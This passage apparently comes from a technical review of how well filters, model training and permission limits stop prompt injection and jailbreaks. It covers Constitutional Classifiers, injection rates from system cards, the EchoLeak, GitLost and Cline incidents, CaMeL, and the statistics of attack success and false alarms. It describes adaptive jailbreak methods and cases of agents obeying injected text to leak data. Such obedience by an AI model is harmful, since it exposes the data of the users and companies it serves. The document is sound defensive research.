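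Tests of jailbreaks show an even sharper contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, reported about 50,000 attempts with fixed templates against each of several leading models. The templates used encodings, role-play and similar techniques, and no more than 0.2% of the attempts succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. Most of these jailbreaks took only one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Fixed templates have evidently become poor tests of current models, and a developer who still relies on them will get reassuring results even if the model is vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

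### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence in favour of filters comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for the user's prompts and one for the model's replies. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language description of what the filters should block and allow, mainly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. They then used a language model to write large numbers of examples of both kinds, in many styles and languages, and trained the filters on them. The output filter checks a reply while the model is still writing it and can stop it halfway.

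In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. This fixed test proves little on its own, but the researchers had also invited people to attack an early version of the filters. Over about two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

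The early version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. The later one raised the share of ordinary traffic the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic put the later version online as a public challenge in February 2025. In a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. These filters failed only after thousands of hours of effort by people who could see every reply, while the filters in Nasr's tests mostly failed within a few dozen attempts.

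*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts the computation for filtering to about one fortieth of what a single large filter needs to read every exchange. A first filter, which needs little computation and uses the model's own internal activity, screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second filter that needs more. The new system also judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look innocent on its own. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

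These results are not directly comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, who counted a single unwanted action as a success. Under Anthropic's standard, someone who got full answers to three of the ten questions would still have failed to find a universal jailbreak. That standard makes sense for weapons, where a person needs many correct answers in a row, but not for an email assistant, which can do serious harm by forwarding one file.

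The subject matter also makes filtering easier. Detailed instructions for producing a nerve agent are recognisable, and very few honest users need them. The attacker also needs a detailed and accurate reply, which an output filter can detect. An injected request to forward a file gives a filter neither advantage. The success of Constitutional Classifiers therefore shows that a filter can withstand determined attackers if the policy is narrow and harmful texts differ clearly from harmless ones, but it is weak evidence that anyone could build an equally strong filter for injections.

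Anthropic still depends on filters of this general kind. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same model, and that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology make it possible to offer Fable to everyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that it had set the safeguards cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That figure is an upper limit on sessions and includes justified blocks, so it can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic above. A blocked question about cybersecurity goes to a less capable model instead of going unanswered, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

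People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. In the same month, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. The company said a wider review of recent use had found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its distinction between general information and dangerous content is fair, because a reply on a forbidden subject may be of no use to anyone planning harm.

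### Injection results in system cards

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Some cards now include success rates for prompt injection attacks, and the most useful also give the number of attempts the attacker had.

VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. A company that used the coding result to judge the risk of a screen-operating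 agent would badly underestimate it.

Later models have much lower rates:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
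| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the Fable 5 card. They are probably shares of all attempts, since a share of scenarios as low as 0.41% would require at least 244 scenarios. They don't show that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to attacks in coding than Opus 4.6, which had a rate of zero, because the attacks may have become stronger in the meantime. Comparing two models is most reliable when one card reports both on the same test.

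The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results from the security company Gray Swan. It also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the model controlled a web browser. This is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, about one in twenty tests of this size would still have no successful attacks.

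TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones in OpenAI's tests. Indirect attacks on two related models, Terra and Luna, succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI developed partly to produce training material. A model may well resist a familiar attacker better than a new one, so the 0.05% success rate for direct attacks may understate the risk. TechRepublic adds that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use. In September 2026, OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

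Much of this progress seems to come from the models rather than the filters around them. Opus 4.6 resisted the coding attacks without safeguards, and adding safeguards helped only moderately in the 200-attempt results for computer use. But the two can work together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that attack success "drops to ~0" when Opus 5's own resistance is combined with injection probes and Auto Mode, the classifier that vets a coding agent's commands. That figure applies to the attacks Anthropic tried, and the case Willison described in August 2026, a month after Opus 5 came out, shows that Auto Mode can still make both kinds of error.

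## What do measured failure rates mean for a system in use?

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try will probably succeed at least once in 300 tries. Other measured rates also need to be converted before a company can use them. A false alarm rate differs from the share of alarms that are false, and two filters in a row can have almost any joint miss rate up to the lower of their individual miss rates. The conversions are short, but they assume independence or random sampling, and an attacker can break both assumptions.

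### A hundred attempts at 1%

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at around the 300th. If a better defence cuts *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

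Attempts are most obviously not independent when the attacker resends the same text. A filter that always gives a text the same score blocks either every copy or none, so sending a hundred copies is no more likely to get one through than sending a single copy.

The formula also overstates the risk if some targets are harder to attack than others. Suppose attempts never work against half of a company's assistants and work 2% of the time against the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds against an assistant picked at random is only 43%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards fit this pattern. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, so at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but the attacker got through in only 78.6% of cases.

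An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, no more than 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce at least one success in 14% of cases, but attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded in 19%. The first-round rate is based on very few successes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

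Dependence between failures also matters when an attacker sends one text to many companies. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a breach, usually between 4 and 17 of them will suffer one. If they all use the same filter and model with the same settings, there could instead be a 99% chance that none suffers a breach and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is much worse for a provider that has to survive the worst case.

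### Alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 email in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless emails. Out of a million emails, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The filter blocks 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless emails, so only 99 of the 10,098 emails it blocks, or about 1%, are attacks.

In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

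share of alarms that are right = π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

For a filter that catches 99% of attacks, this gives:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Alarms that are right if *f* = 1% | Alarms that are right if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Catching the hundredth attack would barely change these figures. When attacks are rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

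A search of the public web shows how strong this effect is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* looked for 3,963 typical injection phrases at 1.2 billion web addresses and found them on 20,350 pages. The researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 of those pages. Many of the other matches came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The phrase list therefore raised a false alarm on only about nine pages in a million, yet more than half of the pages it flagged were false alarms.

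Both π and *f* vary, although the calculation treats them as fixed. An attacker can send 500 emails in an afternoon, which raises π for that day. The false alarm rate depends on the kind of text. At one threshold, ProtectAI v2 blocked 0.5% of web pages and 30.1% of the harmless tool results in an agent benchmark. False alarms also come in clusters. A filter that wrongly blocks a newsletter sent to 2,000 employees raises 2,000 false alarms.

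How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. Microsoft scheduled the worldwide release of an injection detector in its email security product for September 2026. The product classifies emails it identifies as injections as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before any AI system processes them. A false alarm can therefore keep an email from a person as well as from an assistant. A company that received 10,000 emails a day and used the filter from the example above would quarantine about 100 harmless emails for every attack.

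### Two filters in a row

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second filter adds nothing and the joint miss rate is still 10%. In general,

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *c*

where *m*₁ is the first filter's miss rate and *c* is the share of those missed attacks that the second filter also misses. If the second filter misses six in ten of the attacks that got past the first, the joint miss rate is 6%, even though the second filter misses only 10% of attacks overall.

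Filters are likely to miss the same attacks if their developers train them on the same public datasets. Sometimes the individual miss rates alone show that a second filter can't help much. In Biswas's test with instructions to change the form of an answer, ProtectAI v2 missed 69.3% and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.7%. Even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, 69.3% + 96.7% − 100% = 66% of the attacks would get past both.

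Adding a second filter can increase false alarms. If either filter can block a text on its own, and each blocks 1% of harmless texts, the pair blocks between 1% and 2% of them. In the worst case, the company has as many misses as with one filter and twice as many false alarms.

A company can measure *c* by running both filters on the same attacks. But the result only covers those attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for others that both filters miss. A joint miss rate of 1% then mainly affects how long the search takes. This is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' finding that their attacks still got through combined filters.

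### What a clean test can rule out

If a filter's true miss rate is *p*, it catches all of *n* randomly drawn attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A developer whose filter catches all 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses, this upper limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks. One miss in 300 attacks raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

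A 1% limit on the miss rate is less reassuring if attackers can try repeatedly. The test doesn't rule out a miss rate just under 1%, and at that rate there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets past the filter.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 attacks consist of 30 attacks, each in ten trivially different wordings, and the filter treats all ten alike, the developer has only 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 9.5%.

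Even with a properly random sample, the measured failure rate applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorted 15,387 injections from the web and two internet-scanning services into 363 templates. Of these, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, while 144 appeared only once. A filter that missed those 144 templates would miss only 0.9% of the injections, within the 1% limit. But it would fail on 40% of the templates, and an attacker can choose one of those.

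### Injections that got past deployed defences

Most public cases come from researchers who demonstrated an attack and reported it to the vendor. These cases show that an attack can work, but they don't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

EchoLeak, the best-known case, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak data it could access, without the user clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past several defences in a row, including Microsoft's injection classifier. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own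 servers in May, before the public announcement in June. The changes reportedly included an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, the victim would have noticed nothing unusual. A company's records can also undercount attempts. With EchoLeak, the victim would have received one email, however many drafts the attacker had tested elsewhere.

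In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a weakness in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. This feature lets an AI agent read the reports that people file on software projects and act on them without human approval. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a test in which the agent copied a file from a private project into a public comment, despite GitHub's guardrails against this. Noma had set up the test itself, so no customer's file was stolen in it. The agent needed permission to read private projects, so each organisation's exposure depended on how it had configured the feature.

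The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had neither fixed nor documented the weakness. A later Forkast report says that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory.

Some attacks on agents are not injections. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four disclosures from about ten days of July 2026, and the first involves a browser extension that imitates a user's click. The rate at which a filter misses injections in text is irrelevant to that attack, so a count of all attacks on agents would be a poor check on the filter.

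A real attack had already happened in February 2026, with little direct effect on users. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company, which makes an AI coding tool, had used Claude to sort reports that any GitHub user could submit. Claude could also run commands, which created an injection weakness that exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software. A researcher reported the problem on 1 January, but Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the automated sorting within half an hour, but then deleted the wrong credential.

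On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads. The altered version installed a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Cline says that nobody accessed user data and that the package contained no malicious code. The company has since stopped using AI to sort reports and no longer keeps long-lived credentials for publishing on npm, the service that distributes the tool. The harm depended on a slow response and a mistake with a credential as well as on the injection, so nobody could have predicted it from a filter's miss rate.

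Researchers have continued to find similar weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies have released mitigations for flaws that researchers presented in August 2026. In November, a security company showed that a malicious web page could extract private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without triggering an approval prompt. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* coverage describes this as a laboratory demonstration and reports the security company's statement that the Muse team has fixed every weakness involved.

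### How common are injections in real traffic?

The best independent figures come from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* confirmed 12,075 injections on its 9,676 pages, which is about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 81% of these injections themselves. The researchers also classified the aims of all 15,387 injections in their wider collection, sometimes giving one injection several aims:

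| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these injections are therefore attempts by website owners to keep AI systems away, and few resemble EchoLeak. Even the small models the researchers tested obeyed at most 8% of them. At these rates, an agent reading a million random pages would come across about ten injections, spread over about eight pages, and obey fewer than one of them.

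This is a reasonable estimate of the background risk, but it could be far too low for a particular company. The search could only find injections that contained known phrases. Agents also don't read random pages, and an attacker targeting a company will put the injection where its agent is likely to read it. The web figures don't cover email.

Google, which sells AI products, published the results of a similar search of the public web in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI systems, along with a small number of simple attempts to steal data or delete files. These malicious attempts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search left out most social media, and the 32% increase may have started from a very small number.

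Figures on what passes through companies' AI systems come from vendors that sell protection. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what its product observed. These detections are not confirmed attacks, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about this many alarms on traffic with no attacks. A constant false alarm rate would not produce the rise, but Check Point also says that prompts increasingly include large blocks of outside content, and a detector may raise more false alarms on such text.

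Other vendor reports confirm that real attempts occur but do not measure how common they are. Microsoft observed numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Check Point cites Microsoft's count of 50 cases from 31 companies and notes that the companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts containing injections aimed at its AI-based detection system. The browser-agent collection from Chen and colleagues also provides only a count of injections, and calculating a rate would require the number of pages the agent read.

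Check Point's figure of nearly 1% is more than a thousand times the web search's one page in 124,000. With the filter that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be right at the lower figure, and about half at the higher one. Neither figure is a good substitute for a company's own measurements. A company can measure its own rate by having people label a random sample of its inputs, including those the filter passed. If attacks are as rare as 1 in 10,000, though, it would have to label about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

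### What a reliability claim has to name

"Blocks 99% of prompt injections" is too vague to use in any of these calculations. It leaves out which texts count as injections, where they came from, whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts the attacker had, and how much harmless text the filter blocked. A usable claim has to name all of these. Here is an invented one for an office's email assistant:

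| Part of the claim | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No email may make the assistant send a file to an address the user hasn't approved | A filter could meet this policy and still let through the caterer's request for a compliment |
| Population of inputs | Email that the office received in October 2026 | Both error rates may be different for web pages or tool results |
| Attacker | Has a copy of the filter and the assistant, and sees every score | Fixed attacks often succeed far less than adaptive ones |
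| Number of attempts | Up to 100 for each of 60 tasks | A rate for one attempt would look much lower |
| Misses | A working attack got past the filter in 6 of the 60 tasks (10%) | The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20% |
| False alarms | The filter blocked 12 of 10,000 harmless emails (0.12%) | The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.21% |

The two error rates must come from the same version of the filter at the same threshold. Otherwise, a vendor could report misses at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one.

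An office that receives 2,000 harmless emails a day could expect this filter to block two or three of them. It could not use the 10% as its yearly risk of a breach, because the claim does not include how many capable attackers will target that office. It also could not work out the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the result for 100. The other 54 tasks might be secure, or a few more attempts might break them.

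## What can reduce the risk that filters leave?

A company can keep testing and updating its filters, train the model to give less weight to untrusted sources, or limit what the system can do regardless of the text it reads. The first two make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Only the third can guarantee anything about attacks nobody has tried yet. Its guarantees apply to the system's actions and can't ensure that what it writes is true, and the limits make some tasks impossible.

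### Testing and updating

When NIST announced Vassilev's article in June 2026, it recommended that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly look for new attacks, and that developers keep updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams find. It also recommended that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, because it assumes an attack will eventually succeed.

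Each round starts with an attack that works. Someone has to notice it, collect or generate similar examples, retrain the filter, check that the new version doesn't block too much harmless text, and release it. Self-training can do part of this without people if attacks change gradually. The attack keeps working until the release. After that, it and probably its close variants fail, and the attacker looks for another.

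Suppose attackers find 12 new working attacks a year, at random times, and each works for ten days before an update stops it. On average, 0.33 attacks (12 × 10/365) are working at any moment, and at least one is working about 28% of the time. If the company stops each attack after one day instead of ten, at least one is working only about 3% of the time. Attackers still find 12 attacks a year, and each still works for a day.

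The ten days include the time before anyone notices the attack. Sangfor needed 16 to 24 hours for an update after its staff confirmed a problem, but an attacker who uses an injection sparingly might keep it working for months. A red team can reduce the exposure to zero if it finds an attack before attackers do.

NIST's stated goal is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. This seems realistic against an attacker who wants an assistant to praise a product, but less so against one who wants access to a bank's payments. An attacker can also reuse one discovery against every company that has the same weakness. The defender has to keep paying to search for new attacks, and each update can cause new false alarms.

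### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI's ranking of messages, from system down to tool, only helps if the model respects it under attack. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible replies and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

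*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In other words, the model follows a lower role's instructions only if it can do so without breaking a higher role's.

To train this behaviour, the researchers built exercises that combine a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a gap for a lower-priority message. An attacking model tries out messages on the current version of the model being trained, then fills the gap. A short program checks the trained model's reply. The exercises are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually means the model got the priorities wrong. Some contain harmless requests that look forbidden, to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. When the researchers left these out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

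They trained GPT-5 Mini in this way, and the share of injections it resisted in a fixed OpenAI test rose from 44% to 100%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts:

| Model | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

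The people attacked exercises of the same types as those used in training, not an assistant with access to email. The 11.7% therefore doesn't measure resistance to adaptive injections, and it may make the model look more resistant than it is because the exercises were familiar. Still, attempts succeeded nearly four times less often, which is the kind of increase in attackers' effort that NIST wants.

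The researchers also trained a model to attack the finished version of GPT-5 Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, though more slowly when the output monitor was in place. The defensive training made GPT-5 Mini slightly worse in ordinary use. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

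*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, which trains a model to reason, before it answers, about how a request relates to higher-priority instructions. The training cut attack success rates by up to 20 percentage points. PIPETTE uses a similar idea when it checks each action against the user's request. Such results show improvement on the attacks tested, but they put no upper limit on what a new attack could achieve.

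A model that always followed the ranking could still obey the caterer. Read literally, the procedure has the model follow any low-ranking instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one, and ending a summary with praise for the caterer doesn't conflict with a request for a summary. The developer could add a rule that tool results carry no authority, but then the assistant couldn't follow the notes in a calendar invitation even when the user had asked it to.

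### Limiting what the system can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. If an assistant that summarises email has no tool for sending anything, no email can make it send a file. This holds for any wording, language or encoding, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to some degree. All six deliberately give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks.

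Ordinary software can also check the details of an action. The company that keeps drafts for seven years could block the deletion of any file in its drafts folder that is less than seven years old. This would stop both the outside guest who wants the draft to disappear and the new colleague who doesn't know the rule, without anyone having to classify their notes.

### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text

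*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which applies these ideas to a whole assistant. CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the guest list to the caterer, whose address is in the caterer's latest email.

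1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, finds the address in it and sends the guest list there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The planning model never receives the contents.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, and its answer has to be in the form of an email address.
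4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from an outsider's email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted, along with anything the program derives from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might allow the guest list to go only to approved addresses. If this address isn't approved, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

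An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the email. But the injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. In Willison's original design, the guest list would then have gone to the attacker. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw and added the labels and policy checks to fix it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo tests with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The proof shows that CaMeL keeps to its plan and its policy, so the protection is only as good as that plan and policy.

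*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five newer models, without any data policies. In a version of AgentDojo where several agents share each task, using CaMeL in every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

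One of those two, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. A company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks, with no security benefit measurable on this test. The protection may still be worth having, because the test used only fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the absence of successful attacks as evidence of general robustness.

The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent handled the injection safely as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted it into instructions for another agent. That agent's planning model received the injection as a trusted request. In a demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, this attack sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed the problem by making agents pass instructions and data separately, with the interpreter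 enforcing the separation. After the fix, no attack in the test succeeded, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Policy-based defences have had much less adaptive testing than filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small preliminary test of one such defence, in which 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Those rates are encouragingly lower than the 71% to 94% for filters in Nasr's main comparison, but the two tests differ, and the 2026 test did not include CaMeL.

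### When a monitor can be exact

Amer and colleagues also prove a theorem about controls that monitor actions, as a counterpart to their theorem on exact filters. Their monitor receives the sequence of actions a program has performed and the action it would perform next, and can stop the program before that next action. The policy is a set, Bad, of forbidden finite sequences. Doing nothing is always permitted, and if a sequence is forbidden, so is every longer sequence that begins with it. An exact monitor stops a program just before it would break the policy and never stops it otherwise.

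By Theorem 2, a monitor can prevent every violation without cutting short any permitted sequence if and only if the policy is decidable. If no algorithm decides Bad, a monitor that prevents every violation also cuts short infinitely many permitted sequences, and one that never cuts short a permitted sequence lets infinitely many forbidden ones through.

If an algorithm decides Bad, the monitor can run it on the sequence so far plus the next action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide Bad by giving it a sequence's actions one at a time, because the monitor lets the whole sequence through only if the policy permits it.

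For many useful policies, Bad is easy to decide. To enforce the ban on deleting customer records, for instance, the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. A policy can also depend on earlier actions. It might forbid payments that bring the day's total above $1,000, or any outside email after the assistant has opened a confidential file. The monitor must be able to observe every relevant action and stop it in time.

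Amer and colleagues also show a limit to this advantage. If the policy forbids delivering certain texts, the monitor has to classify each text before it goes out. If no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor can enforce the policy exactly. A ban on email to outside addresses is easy to enforce, but a ban on misleading email gives the monitor the same problem as a filter. Nobody has defined "misleading" precisely enough to try to prove it undecidable. The practical difficulty is that an email may not contain the facts needed to check it.

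### False content in a permitted report

Aljumaily and colleagues encountered this limit in an experiment in late 2026. They assigned 13 tasks in a simulated workplace to two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and hid injections in what the models read. They tested each defence against 156 attacks per model. The strictest policy allowed only the actions the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

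| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Thorough checks on the details of each action | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions specific to the task | 1.3% (2 of 156) | 7.7% (12 of 156) |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a language model as detector | 10% | 0% |

Under the strictest policy, the models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, but the monitor blocked nearly all of these attempts. The attacks that got through all came from one task, writing a status report about pressure readings. The monitor allowed the report because the user had authorised it, but the injection made its contents false. Each task was tested with 12 attacks, and on this one 2 succeeded with the smaller model and all 12 with the larger.

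The detector did better than the monitor on the larger model. But the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and adaptive attackers have beaten most filters that performed this well in tests. The monitor's failures are easier to plan for, because they all involved false content in an action that the policy allowed. Combining the two defences stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44% of ordinary tasks, against 71% with the monitor alone.

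These results somewhat overstate how well the monitor would work in an office. The policy exactly matched the researchers' definition of an authorised action, and no real company could count on such a match. The researchers also counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so they may have missed some successful attacks.

### Who writes the policy?

People describe what an assistant is for in ordinary language, and someone has to turn that into rules a program can check. Bensalem and colleagues list automatically translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard himself.

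Gaps in the rules can substantially increase harm. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model, which tries every attack available to it. The average harm more than doubled when each policy rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

Semantic drift affects policies too. Suppose a rule lets staff records go only to "colleagues", which the monitor's list defines as everyone on the payroll. The company then hires contractors, and people start calling them colleagues as well. The monitor will keep enforcing the old meaning perfectly until someone changes the list, so a person has to decide whether contractors count.

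### What human approval adds

A person can judge some cases that a policy can't, such as whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the caterer. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 when he was tired from jet lag.

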